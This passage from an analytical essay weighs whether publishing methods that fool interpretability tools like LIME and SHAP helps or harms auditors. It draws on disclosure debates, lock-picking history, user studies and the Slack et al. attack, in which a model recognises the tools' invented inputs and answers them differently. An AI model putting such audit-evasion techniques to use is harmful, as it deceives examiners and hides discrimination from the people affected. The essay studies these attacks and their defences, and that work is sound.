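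Their best case for openness also involves a detector. The United States introduced a fingerprint system to stop known terrorists at the border. Using public data on fingerprint readers, Wein and Baveja found that terrorists could exploit the system by making their prints harder to read. They also found that taking more fingerprints from people whose prints were poor improved the system's performance, even against people who knew exactly how it worked. The program's managers had not asked outside experts for help because they had never considered that anyone might game the system this way. The government began adopting a version of the remedy.

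Publication can also push people to fix a weakness they would otherwise ignore. American power companies got serious about stockpiling spare parts for vulnerable substations only after many articles drew attention to the problem. But protecting one target can send attackers to another. A bank that can no longer impress an examiner with a SHAP ranking might offer a different kind of explanation whose weaknesses nobody has published yet.

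### What makes knowledge favor attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) brought these ideas to AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages started an argument about publication. Several researchers who favored openness borrowed their reasons from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those reasons would carry over to AI, and listed the factors that determine whether knowledge is more useful for causing harm or preventing it.

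Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would have obtained the knowledge without its publication. Would-be attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by researchers, that another team would soon have published the same thing, because if every team reasoned that way, every team would publish. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want for the whole field. They also warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers, since a government might be able to invent a method that most other wrongdoers could not.

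What defenders would already know without the paper matters too. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, they hardly need a paper to learn about it. A warning is more useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones matter, and interpretability tools seem closer to this case. An auditor could easily guess that a dishonest bank will try to mislead, but not that LIME's invented applicants make this possible.

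Attackers must also be able to find and use the published method. Some may never see the paper or may not understand it, and others may lack the money, skill or additional knowledge that the method requires. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone of capability. A lender with a few competent data scientists might be in this zone for a fooling method. A leading AI company could perhaps develop such a method without help, and a lender that buys a finished model might be unable to change it.

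What researchers release determines who benefits most. A new idea is most useful to highly capable people who had nearly found it themselves, while code is most useful to people who could not have written it. Geirhos and colleagues released their code, which makes their results easier to check but also helps less skilled deceivers. Even purely defensive knowledge can help attackers, because someone who knows how a detector works can adjust an attack until the detector misses it. The same could happen to a published check for manipulated explanations.

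The remaining factors concern the defense. Shevlane and Dafoe consider how many people will work on a solution after publication, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Whether a solution exists depends partly on whether the weakness is superficial or part of the basic design, and on whether detecting an attack is enough to stop it or the attack would overwhelm any defense. A website's owner can repair it for all its users at once, but other remedies require thousands of people to change their equipment or habits.

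Most of these points favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers could also keep finding flaws by themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think publication often improves security in this field, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

They expect AI research to do worse because many misuses of AI exploit social habits. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognizing people by voice is a useful and deeply ingrained habit, and no software update can remove it. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train against a detector, and using one on telephone calls could require surveillance and would produce false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI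 research does more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

Their argument is about AI that people use to attack others, which is different from a method for fooling interpretability tools. Developers can sometimes repair an interpretability tool and distribute a new version. But examiners trust the tool out of habit, and in many offices that trust is also part of a procedure or contract, so updating a tool such as SHAP does not change how examiners work or what a regulator's handbook says.

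### Locks without a patch

Shevlane and Dafoe use mechanical locks as an example of a weakness that is hard to fix. Many offices, schools and apartment buildings have master-keyed systems, in which each door has its own key and a master key opens all of them. Blaze (2002), in *Cryptology and Physical Security*, showed that someone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the master key. The attack required little skill and no suspicious behavior, and the available countermeasures gave only limited protection. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, told building owners that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed short of replacing the system with one that has no master key. Each building would have to do this separately and would lose the convenience it had bought the system for.

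Publication seems hard to defend if one considers only the buildings that already had such locks, because it told every tenant with bad intentions about a weakness that most landlords could not afford to remove. Blaze had first spent several months privately informing the lock industry, law enforcement and security experts. He published more widely when he saw evidence that the details were circulating underground and judged that a warning would now do more good than harm.

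In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) reports that angry locksmiths wrote to him about the attack on locks he had published. Most complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. People had told him that the industry had known about it for over half a century and had not warned its customers. Meanwhile, burglars and curious students had rediscovered similar methods. Lock designs that resisted the attack existed but had sold poorly, which Blaze blamed on customers not knowing why they might want one.

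Shevlane and Dafoe emphasize that owners could not easily repair existing locks, but Blaze argues that fifty years of secrecy had led people to keep installing new ones with the same weakness, which is a reason to publish. A weakness without a patch can still be worth publishing if many people have yet to decide what to buy. In interpretability, regulators and companies are still deciding which evidence about a model to accept, so a warning before they write a tool into their rules could spare them an expensive change later.

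The three cases compare roughly as follows:

| | Flaw in common software | Weakness in master-keyed locks | Fooling method for an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would attackers know without publication?** | Often | Some had for decades | Uncertain |
| **Is there a remedy?** | Usually a complete one | Replacing the system, or limited countermeasures | Sometimes a repair or an extra check, but some limits remain, such as those Geirhos and colleagues proved |
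| **How does the remedy spread?** | Often by automatic update | Building by building | By update for the tool, but auditor by auditor for the practice of relying on it |

### What researchers have measured in software

Software is the field with the most data on these questions, and not all of it supports disclosure. In 2017, the research organization RAND published a study of more than 200 flaws that were unknown to the software's makers when someone first found them. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports that 40% were still unknown to the public. The flaws remained undisclosed for 6.9 years on average, and the median time to develop a working attack was 22 days.

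RAND's figures suggested that attackers rarely were quick to find the same software flaws as researchers. If they had been, secrecy would be pointless. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017), a presentation of the results, put the rate of independent rediscovery at 5.7% a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* put it below 1% for the first ninety days. At a constant 5.7% a year, someone else would still find about 44% of such flaws within ten years.

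The figures come from a small and possibly unusual collection. Lawfare also notes that RAND measured how often flaws became public, which is not quite the same as how often an adversary found one in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, one practitioner thought a typical flaw stayed usable for only about a year.

AI has since made rediscovery more common, at least in some projects. When researchers report a flaw privately, everyone involved often agrees to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while maintainers prepare a patch. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, wrote on an open-source security mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security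 bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, had been reported by more than one person. Another participant in that discussion had seen little sign of this, having reported about a dozen flaws to one major project without anyone yet calling any of them a duplicate.

One experiment may help explain why these experiences differ. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran 300 repeated scans to see whether AI tools would report the same flaws each time they examined the same JavaScript code. Findings that matched the benchmark's list of known flaws were stable, but the others varied heavily from run to run. Two people using the same model may therefore both find the more recognizable flaws but differ on the rest. This makes it risky to apply a general rediscovery rate to any single discovery, whether in software or in an interpretability tool.

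Publication seems to make attacks come earlier. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure led to attacks that came earlier, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. If attacks only come earlier, the harm depends on how many users have installed a patch by then.

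Most published flaws never lead to a known attack. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a powerful model to secure their software, produced more than 23,000 findings. These had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). However, the largest AI bug-finding programs started only in April and May, so the half-year figures are weak evidence of their full effect.

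The attacks that do happen now come sooner after disclosure. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that half of the flaws attackers used in early 2026 had a first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days the year before. For about 23%, the first attack came on or before the day of disclosure, so at least some attackers had not needed the publication. Bagnall adds that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone now includes less skilled people.

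Defenders have had trouble keeping up. Stanley, who coordinates reports for large open-source projects with a maximum embargo of 90 days, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Microsoft's monthly update dealt with 622 flaws in July 2026, up from the previous record of 206 in June. Installing patches can also be slow. Some of Bagnall's colleagues seem to spend all their working time planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, although ordinary programs on their own workstations update unnoticed.

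AI has therefore strengthened one argument for publishing software flaws, which is that others are more likely to find them anyway. But it has also weakened the assumptions that attackers need time and that patches arrive quickly. The attack figures can't simply be applied to fooling methods, because a computer break-in often leaves traces that investigators can count. When a fooling method succeeds, the auditor writes a favorable report, so a low number of known cases would be weak evidence that deception is rare.

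### A worked example

Since no such counts exist to settle the matter, an illustration with invented numbers can at least show which quantities matter. Suppose auditors examine 100 providers that have something to hide. Before publication, 5% of these providers know a fooling method, and 60% of auditors rely on the interpretability tool alone. Assume that every provider who knows the method uses it, that it always deceives an auditor who relies on the tool alone, and that other auditors always catch it. The number of deceived auditors is then

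100 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 3

After publication, 20% of the providers know the method. If half of the reliant auditors respond to the warning by running other tests as well, reliance falls to 30%, and the number of deceived auditors doubles to 100 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 6. If reliance falls to 10%, only 2 are deceived. Knowledge of the method has become four times as common, so publication reduces deliberate deception only if reliance falls below 15%, a quarter of its old level.

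This leaves out providers with nothing to hide. Suppose auditors also examine 1,000 of these, and the tool's ordinary errors mislead 2% of the auditors who rely on it alone. If 60% of auditors rely on it alone, they reach 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.02 = 12 wrong conclusions. If 30% do, they reach 6.

| | Providers with something to hide who know the method | Auditors who rely on the tool alone | Deliberate deceptions | Errors in honest audits | Total |
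|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 5% | 60% | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| After, if auditors ignore the warning | 20% | 60% | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| After, if half of the reliant auditors change | 20% | 30% | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| After, at the break-even point for deception | 20% | 15% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After, if most reliant auditors change | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At 30% reliance, publication reduces the total from 15 to 12, even though deliberate deception has doubled. Publication breaks even on the total when reliance falls to 37.5%, which is much easier to reach than 15%. People who disagree about publication may therefore agree on all the numbers and disagree only about whether to count the honest audits.

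Shevlane and Dafoe's main framework would not count them, since it covers only intentional misuse. They discuss unintended harm in an appendix, where they suggest that the same factors could apply to people who use a published technology carelessly, such as a biology laboratory with poor safety standards. But an auditor misled by a tool about an honest provider differs from the careless laboratory, because the tool was already in use and making errors before publication. Publication gives the auditor a reason to be more careful with the tool, and in this illustration that benefit decides the outcome.

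The result also depends on what would have happened without publication. If 10% of the dishonest providers would have learned the method anyway, secrecy would have led to 6 deceptions at 60% reliance. Publication with 30% reliance would then lead to the same number of deliberate deceptions and halve the errors in honest audits.

Adding up the cases treats every mistake as equally bad, which is hard to justify. An error in an honest audit might only cause a fair bank some trouble and expense, while a deliberate deception lets an unfair bank go on rejecting people because of their race. Suppose one deception does as much harm as w honest errors. At 30% reliance, the harm in this example is 3w + 12 before publication and 6w + 6 after it. Publication therefore increases harm if a deception is more than twice as harmful as an honest error, unless more auditors change their practice. At 15% reliance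 or below, publication reduces harm for any w.

The model also leaves out the time and money that extra tests take. An auditor with a limited budget may respond to the warning by dropping the tool without replacing it, and would then miss problems that the tool would have revealed despite its faults.

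## Does a published warning protect the people who rely on explanations?

In the worked example, publishing a fooling method reduced harm only if enough auditors stopped relying on the tool alone. Geirhos and colleagues assume this kind of change when they argue that a warning deprives deceivers of an unsuspecting audience. Their argument would fail if people were already wary of explanations, if the warning never reached the people who need it, or if those people heard it but didn't change what they do.

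### Law students and a biased bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied trust in explanations with 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. They showed the students 37 facts that courts record about defendants and asked which ones a model should use to predict whether someone released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students clearly wanted the model to ignore race and gender. They most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

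Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail time and missed court dates. Because the model consisted of readable if-then rules, they could show it directly to some students to learn what people thought of it when they knew how it worked. Other students each saw one of three explanations, also sets of rules, that matched the model's predictions for 97% to 99% of the defendants in the test data. Each of the 41 students in this stage answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

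| What the students saw | Did it mention race and gender? | Did it mention jail time and missed court dates? | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Each had only about ten members, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 10% and 70% is large even for groups this small.

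An explanation can leave out race and still match a model that uses it, if other facts reveal a person's race. Suppose everyone in one postcode is Black and everyone in another is white. A model that rejects people by race then makes the same decisions as one that rejects them by postcode, so an explanation that mentions only postcode matches every decision but is false. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can be misleading in this way even when it matches the model perfectly, so checking it against the model's predictions does not rule this out.

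Before the students started, Lakkaraju and Bastani warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' trust despite this warning suggests that a warning may not be enough. But every group received it, so the study can't show whether trust would have been even higher without it. The warning was also abstract, and students might have reacted differently if they had been told that someone could have left race out on purpose.

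Letting people ask their own questions may work better. When six other students could request different explanations of the model, such as one showing how it treated defendants of different races, only one student trusted the model.

### Data scientists whom nobody was deceiving

Data scientists should be harder to mislead. In the 2020 paper *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalized additive model, which is simple enough for people to plot each feature's effect separately.

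The researchers designed the task around six problems that data scientists often meet. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing data might do. The plots then showed a spike in income at 38. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used. One of these participants said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right."

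Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but were about as willing as the others to deploy it. Across all groups, roughly two thirds leaned toward deployment. For each type of plot, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant.

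A newer experiment suggests that such tools can leave people worse informed than having no tool. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a data set and a model. Those with static plots from an interpretability tool spent a fifth as much time on the task as those with no tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers think that people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and that a plot gives them one early. They had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder, but participants who used them also gave inaccurate answers and found the work more demanding. This counts against the encouraging result from the six law students, although those students already had a specific suspicion about race.

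None of these participants was a professional auditor, and someone whose job is to suspect the provider might do better. But the studies give good reason to think people trust explanations too much, even people with technical training. They also suggest that publishing a warning does not quickly correct this. A method for fooling SHAP, one of the tools tested in the 2024 experiment, had been public for more than four years when that experiment appeared.

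### How far the warning has traveled

Some of the people who write rules for AI have heard the warning. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) partly to alert experts on the committees working out how to apply the EU's AI Act. The agency questions whether post-hoc explanations are secure and reliable enough for assessing AI products. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*, the agency's concerns include disagreement between tools and the possibility of manipulation.

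*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, discusses the security weaknesses of explanation tools. Two of its four authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a German company that tests and certifies technology. Barez and colleagues, who study the inner workings of models, list false confidence and malicious exploitation among the risks of their field.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) gave banking supervisors a similar message in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Their list of weaknesses in explanation tools draws on Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment and on Bordt and Finck (2022), who concluded that when the parties have opposed interests, post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to provide the transparency the law requires.

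Pérez-Cruz and colleagues changed the warning somewhat when they summarized it. They write that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how someone can manipulate a model to give misleading explanations, but in the experiment only the explanation changed, not the model. A supervisor who relies on the summary might inspect a bank's model for tampering and find none, because the bank had only chosen which explanation to present.

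It also took nearly six years for the experiment to appear in this paper. Supervisors may well have heard about the problem earlier, but a dishonest provider could have read the original on the day it came out. Any such delay resembles the row of the worked example in which auditors ignore the warning and deceptions quadruple.

LIME and SHAP remain popular. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a 2024 survey by British financial authorities in which SHAP and feature importance were the methods firms used most. By their summary, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers might have to run tools such as Shapley values or LIME alongside complex systems, "with recognition of the limitations of such techniques." Where the risk is high or the tools are too limited, the association suggests considering a simpler model instead.

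Private advisers recommend the same tools. CDBF, a Swiss publisher of commentary on banking law, advises banks to include SHAP and LIME tests in independent reviews and to train their staff in the limits of these tools. ADVISORI, a German consultancy, advertises SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations on its page *Explainable AI (XAI)* as a way to make a client's system "audit-ready." Supervisors are also building their own tools. In August 2025, the Bank for International Settlements announced a project with authorities in Hong Kong and Britain to develop prototype explanation tools for models used by banks, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published their list of weaknesses a month later.

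An examiner who knows SHAP's weaknesses can still reasonably use it alongside other checks. But an insurer can learn little about what to do from a phrase such as "recognition of the limitations". If a tool is merely noisy, running it more often or on more data may help. If the provider can control the result, repeating the test only produces the same false answer, and the examiner needs a different kind of evidence.

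Regulators still have time to write more specific advice into the rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States on managing the risks of models, and found that only a couple mention explainability explicitly.

### The attack on LIME and SHAP

A warning can also lead researchers to repair the tool, which would protect even auditors who never hear about the weakness. LIME and SHAP are a good test of this because Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, identified a specific fault, which is that a model can recognize the tools' invented inputs and answer them differently. (Their paper appeared online in 2019 and at a conference in 2020.)

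Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets, using models that based their decisions only on race or gender. They counted how often the attack moved that feature out of first place in the explanation.

| Data set | Deciding feature | Cases in which the attack misled LIME | Cases in which it misled SHAP | Decisions on real cases that stayed the same in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
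| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities and their crime rates | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Fooling LIME required no change to any decision about real cases. Fooling SHAP was harder. The disguised models decided 9% to 25% of real cases differently from the original, and another version of the attack succeeded in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. SHAP's scores have to add up to a fixed total, so they tend to spread over several features, which makes it harder to completely hide the feature the model really uses.

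The models in this experiment were very crude. The one for defendants, for example, labeled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. An auditor with a list of real decisions and each defendant's race would have noticed this immediately, without any interpretability tool. More subtle discrimination would be harder to detect this way, but the example shows that auditors who lose confidence in SHAP can still find some discrimination by checking the decisions directly.

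### Two repairs and their tests

Most repairs try to make the inputs that the tool tests more realistic. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes several earlier attempts. One version of SHAP compares a person with similar people instead of the whole population, and one version of LIME follows restrictions written by an expert. Both reduced the deception, but Carmichael and Scheirer note that the quality of the SHAP version's explanations is uncertain and that the LIME version needs restrictions tailored to each subject area.

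In their own method, the auditor first records the model's decisions on a sample of real cases. When LIME or SHAP queries the model about an invented applicant, the method compares the model's answer with its decisions on the most similar real applicants. Suppose a lender's model rejects real applicants because of their race but judges invented ones by some harmless feature. Many of its answers about invented applicants will then differ from its decisions on similar real ones. The auditor can treat this as a sign of deception, or discard the suspicious answers and compute the explanation from the rest.

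Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three data sets, with five disguised models and three honest ones for each tool. The method gives every model a suspicion score. With SHAP, no honest model scored above 0.00 and no disguised model scored below 0.12. With LIME, the highest score for an honest model was 0.11 and the lowest for a disguised one was 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer report that a threshold between these values catches every deception without a false alarm. However, an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know in advance where to set it.

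Their method also improved the explanations. In one test on the defendant data, the attack reduced the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model actually used to 0.10. Their method raised it to 0.31, the same as for an undisguised model.

However, Carmichael and Scheirer tested only the original attack. They assumed a deceiver who doesn't know which tool the auditor uses or when the audit takes place, and who hasn't tried to get around the repair. They also left out a deceiver who disguises only some of the answers, and they cite earlier work that found infrequent manipulation difficult to detect. In practice, realistic samples can be expensive to collect, and the auditor may have to spread the questions over time so that the provider doesn't notice the audit.

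In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler repair. They multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to combine the two tools' strengths. SHAP begins to fail when a model is only moderately good at recognizing invented inputs, but it gets worse gradually, while LIME fails later and abruptly. They measured how well the model recognized invented inputs with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. The combination usually gave the right explanation until this score reached about 0.75, and above that it became gradually less reliable.

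This helps most against a mediocre attack. When Carmichael and Scheirer reproduced the original attack on the defendant data, it distinguished real inputs from LIME's invented ones with 99% accuracy. Accuracy is a different measure from the F1 score, but the result suggests that a competent deceiver would already be in the range where the combination helps less. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are weaker because they did not build an attack aimed at their own method. They also did not compare the quality of its explanations with that of ordinary LIME and SHAP.

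Publishing the attack helped researchers test defenses against it. Chauhan and colleagues used the code that Slack and colleagues had released, and Carmichael and Scheirer recreated the same attack. Without a published attack, both teams would have had to invent one before they could tell whether their defense worked. But a deceiver can also read about the defenses, and neither team tested its defense against someone who had read about it.

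According to Baniecki and Biecek, researchers still disagree about whether it is more effective to improve the explanation tools or to train models that are harder to manipulate. Only better tools can realistically help an auditor facing a dishonest provider, because the provider trains the model.

A repair also doesn't help people who don't install it, as with the more secure locks that sold poorly. CDBF, ADVISORI and the insurance supervisors all refer to LIME and SHAP (or Shapley values) by their ordinary names, so people who follow their advice will probably use the standard versions.

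### Warnings without a replacement

If no reliable fix exists, publishing the method could leave people worse off. An auditor with a deadline and no other tool may ignore the warning. Another may start to distrust all explanations, including accurate ones from honest providers. Those providers would then have less reason to put effort into their explanations.

The law students mostly trusted the misleading explanations despite the notice they received. In the study of 11 data scientists, two did the opposite and relied on the tools less than they could have. One of them became skeptical after failing to understand how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to go back and check every answer, and eventually stopped relying on the tool.

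However, giving up a tool is not always a loss. In the 2024 experiment, participants without an interpretability tool gave more accurate answers than those who had static plots. But they could still explore the data and the model themselves, which an outside auditor often can't do. If an auditor can only query a bank's model, abandoning SHAP might leave them very little to work with.

A less drastic response is to keep using the tools for exploration but stop treating their output as proof. The German agency takes roughly this position, considering explanation methods beneficial for research and for improving models in industry but doubting their use in formal assessments. Geirhos and colleagues recommended much the same for feature visualization. With SHAP, this would mean investigating just as thoroughly when race is near the bottom of the ranking as when it is near the top, so a provider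 would gain little from a low ranking for race. Carmichael and Scheirer add that even an untrustworthy tool can help expose a dishonest provider, because a model's suspicious answers to invented questions are evidence of deception.

But exploration is only safe if people follow up on what they find. The 11 data scientists were exploring and nobody was trying to deceive them, yet most took the plots at face value. In the survey, the people who used the tools as intended were the ones who doubted the model or wanted more tests before deploying it. Skeptical participants in the 2024 experiment also tended to give more accurate answers, although careful work may have made them skeptical rather than the reverse.

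None of these studies measured how many auditors change their practice after reading about a fooling method, so they can't show whether reliance falls by three quarters, the drop needed in the worked example for deliberate deception to decline. They do suggest that a warning has a better chance of working if it includes specific instructions. An examiner who reads that SHAP has limitations still has to work out what to do about them. It would be more useful to tell the examiner that a low rank for race is not evidence of fairness, and that the next step is to compare the bank's real decisions by race.

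## Would deceivers have the methods anyway?

Publishing a fooling method does little harm if dishonest providers learn nothing useful from it, even if few auditors heed the warning. In the worked example, the damage came from the method spreading among dishonest providers. People who favor publication often argue that wrongdoers already know these methods. Locksmiths debated the same point in the 1850s, and there is some evidence of which side was right.

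### The lock controversy of 1851

During London's Great Exhibition, Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American lock company's representative, picked two British locks famous for being unpickable. By most accounts, the Chubb "detector" lock took him less than half an hour. The Bramah lock had been in its maker's shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs took 51 hours, spread over 16 days. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) describes the alarm that followed. The Times feared that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people, and some journalists deliberately left out how Hobbs had done it.

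In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853, ed. Charles Tomlinson), Hobbs and Dodd called it a fallacy to fear that discussing lock-picking would teach thieves. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," they wrote, and knew a good deal about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. They compared the controversy to a recent exposure of how sellers adulterated London's milk. Timid people had worried that it would teach milkmen to cheat, but the milkmen already knew how, and only the buyers learned anything. Hobbs had a commercial interest in this argument, since he sold locks that competed with the ones he had picked.

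Hobbs and Dodd seem to have been wrong about the method that mattered. According to Churchill, British experts had believed for decades that only other techniques could open such locks, and Hobbs's systematic approach was apparently new to Britain, although someone may have tried it on a Bramah lock in 1817. A passage in Price, *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856), says that the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but that very few people knew this. Hobbs then "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it," if they had "the requisite tools and fingers." A method can apparently be in print for years without reaching the people who would misuse it, until someone demonstrates it publicly.

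Price's book was so detailed that some bankers called it "The Burglars' Bible," according to the Victorian Web. But Price thought locks would improve faster if competitors shared what they knew.

Burglars made little use of this instruction. Churchill reports that Price asked widely and could not find a single thief who had picked a good modern lock. A decade later, Price examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that only two involved picking. The thieves who stole gold from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 had copied the keys. In 1865, a gang broke into a jeweler's safe in Cornhill by hammering wedges into the frame and wrenching the door open. Publication did little harm because burglars had easier ways in, whether or not they knew Hobbs's method.

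It also did less good than its supporters hoped. Locksmiths brought out new designs, several made to resist Hobbs's technique, but Churchill argues that the contests led manufacturers to focus on locks and neglect safes. In *Security and visions of the criminal* (2016), Churchill adds that the security industry helped shape the popular image of the thief as a technical expert. Researchers who design clever attacks on SHAP could likewise come to imagine clever deceivers and overlook a bank that misleads its examiner in a simpler way.

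### Who could find a fooling method

Some providers could probably find a fooling method without help, since the weaknesses do not seem very hard to find once people start looking. Noppel and Wressnegger list about thirty papers, by many groups, that attack explanations. About half of these attacks only alter inputs, which would be of limited use to a bank under examination, but more than a dozen change the model or the whole system. Within about two years, researchers published four attacks on feature visualization alone, including those by Nanfack and colleagues and Bareeva and colleagues.

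However, these were not thirty independent discoveries, because researchers read and build on one another's work. These researchers are also specialists of a kind that a leading AI company employs but a regional lender probably does not, so without publication the company may be much more likely than the lender to have the methods.

A bank does have an advantage that burglars lacked because, like the milkman, it controls the product and knows it better than the inspector does. But a milkman can water milk without knowing how the inspector's instruments work, while a fooling method depends on a specific weakness in the examiner's tool.

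### Choosing a flattering explanation

A provider may not need a fooling method, because different tools often explain the same decision differently, and even one tool can produce several explanations. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), say it arises because a model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision. Each tool has to rely on its own assumptions about what counts as important.

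In their example, a model refused credit to a person in an Australian data set. They compared the results of nine counterfactual tools, which look for changes to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. One tool found no answer. Another changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, a third changed only the entry for other investments, and a fourth changed all fourteen entries, including the applicant's sex. A bank that preferred not to discuss sex could report the explanation about the bank account. This would be technically correct, because the model would have approved the same person with a bank account.

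Providers can also change a tool's settings, or rerun a tool whose output is partly random and keep the result they like. None of this requires changing the model, so even a lender that bought a model it cannot alter can do it. Goethals and colleagues add that the practice is unregulated and not necessarily illegal. They also describe motives besides hiding discrimination. A carmaker might prefer an explanation in which human error caused an accident, and an employer might give older applicants advice they cannot act on.

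Honest people also have to choose between conflicting explanations, which makes it easier for dishonest people to hide a self-serving choice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed met conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite tool, or did not know how to settle them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned that explanations that highlight selected features give decision makers "unchecked power."

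Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether an auditor could catch a provider doing this. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's real criterion. This is hard to detect because the auditor sees only the criterion the provider claims to have used, and several reasonable criteria can each rank a different explanation first.

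One of their examples is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom a model refuses a loan. Two of the changes that would reverse the decision are:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance from her real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Explanation B | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

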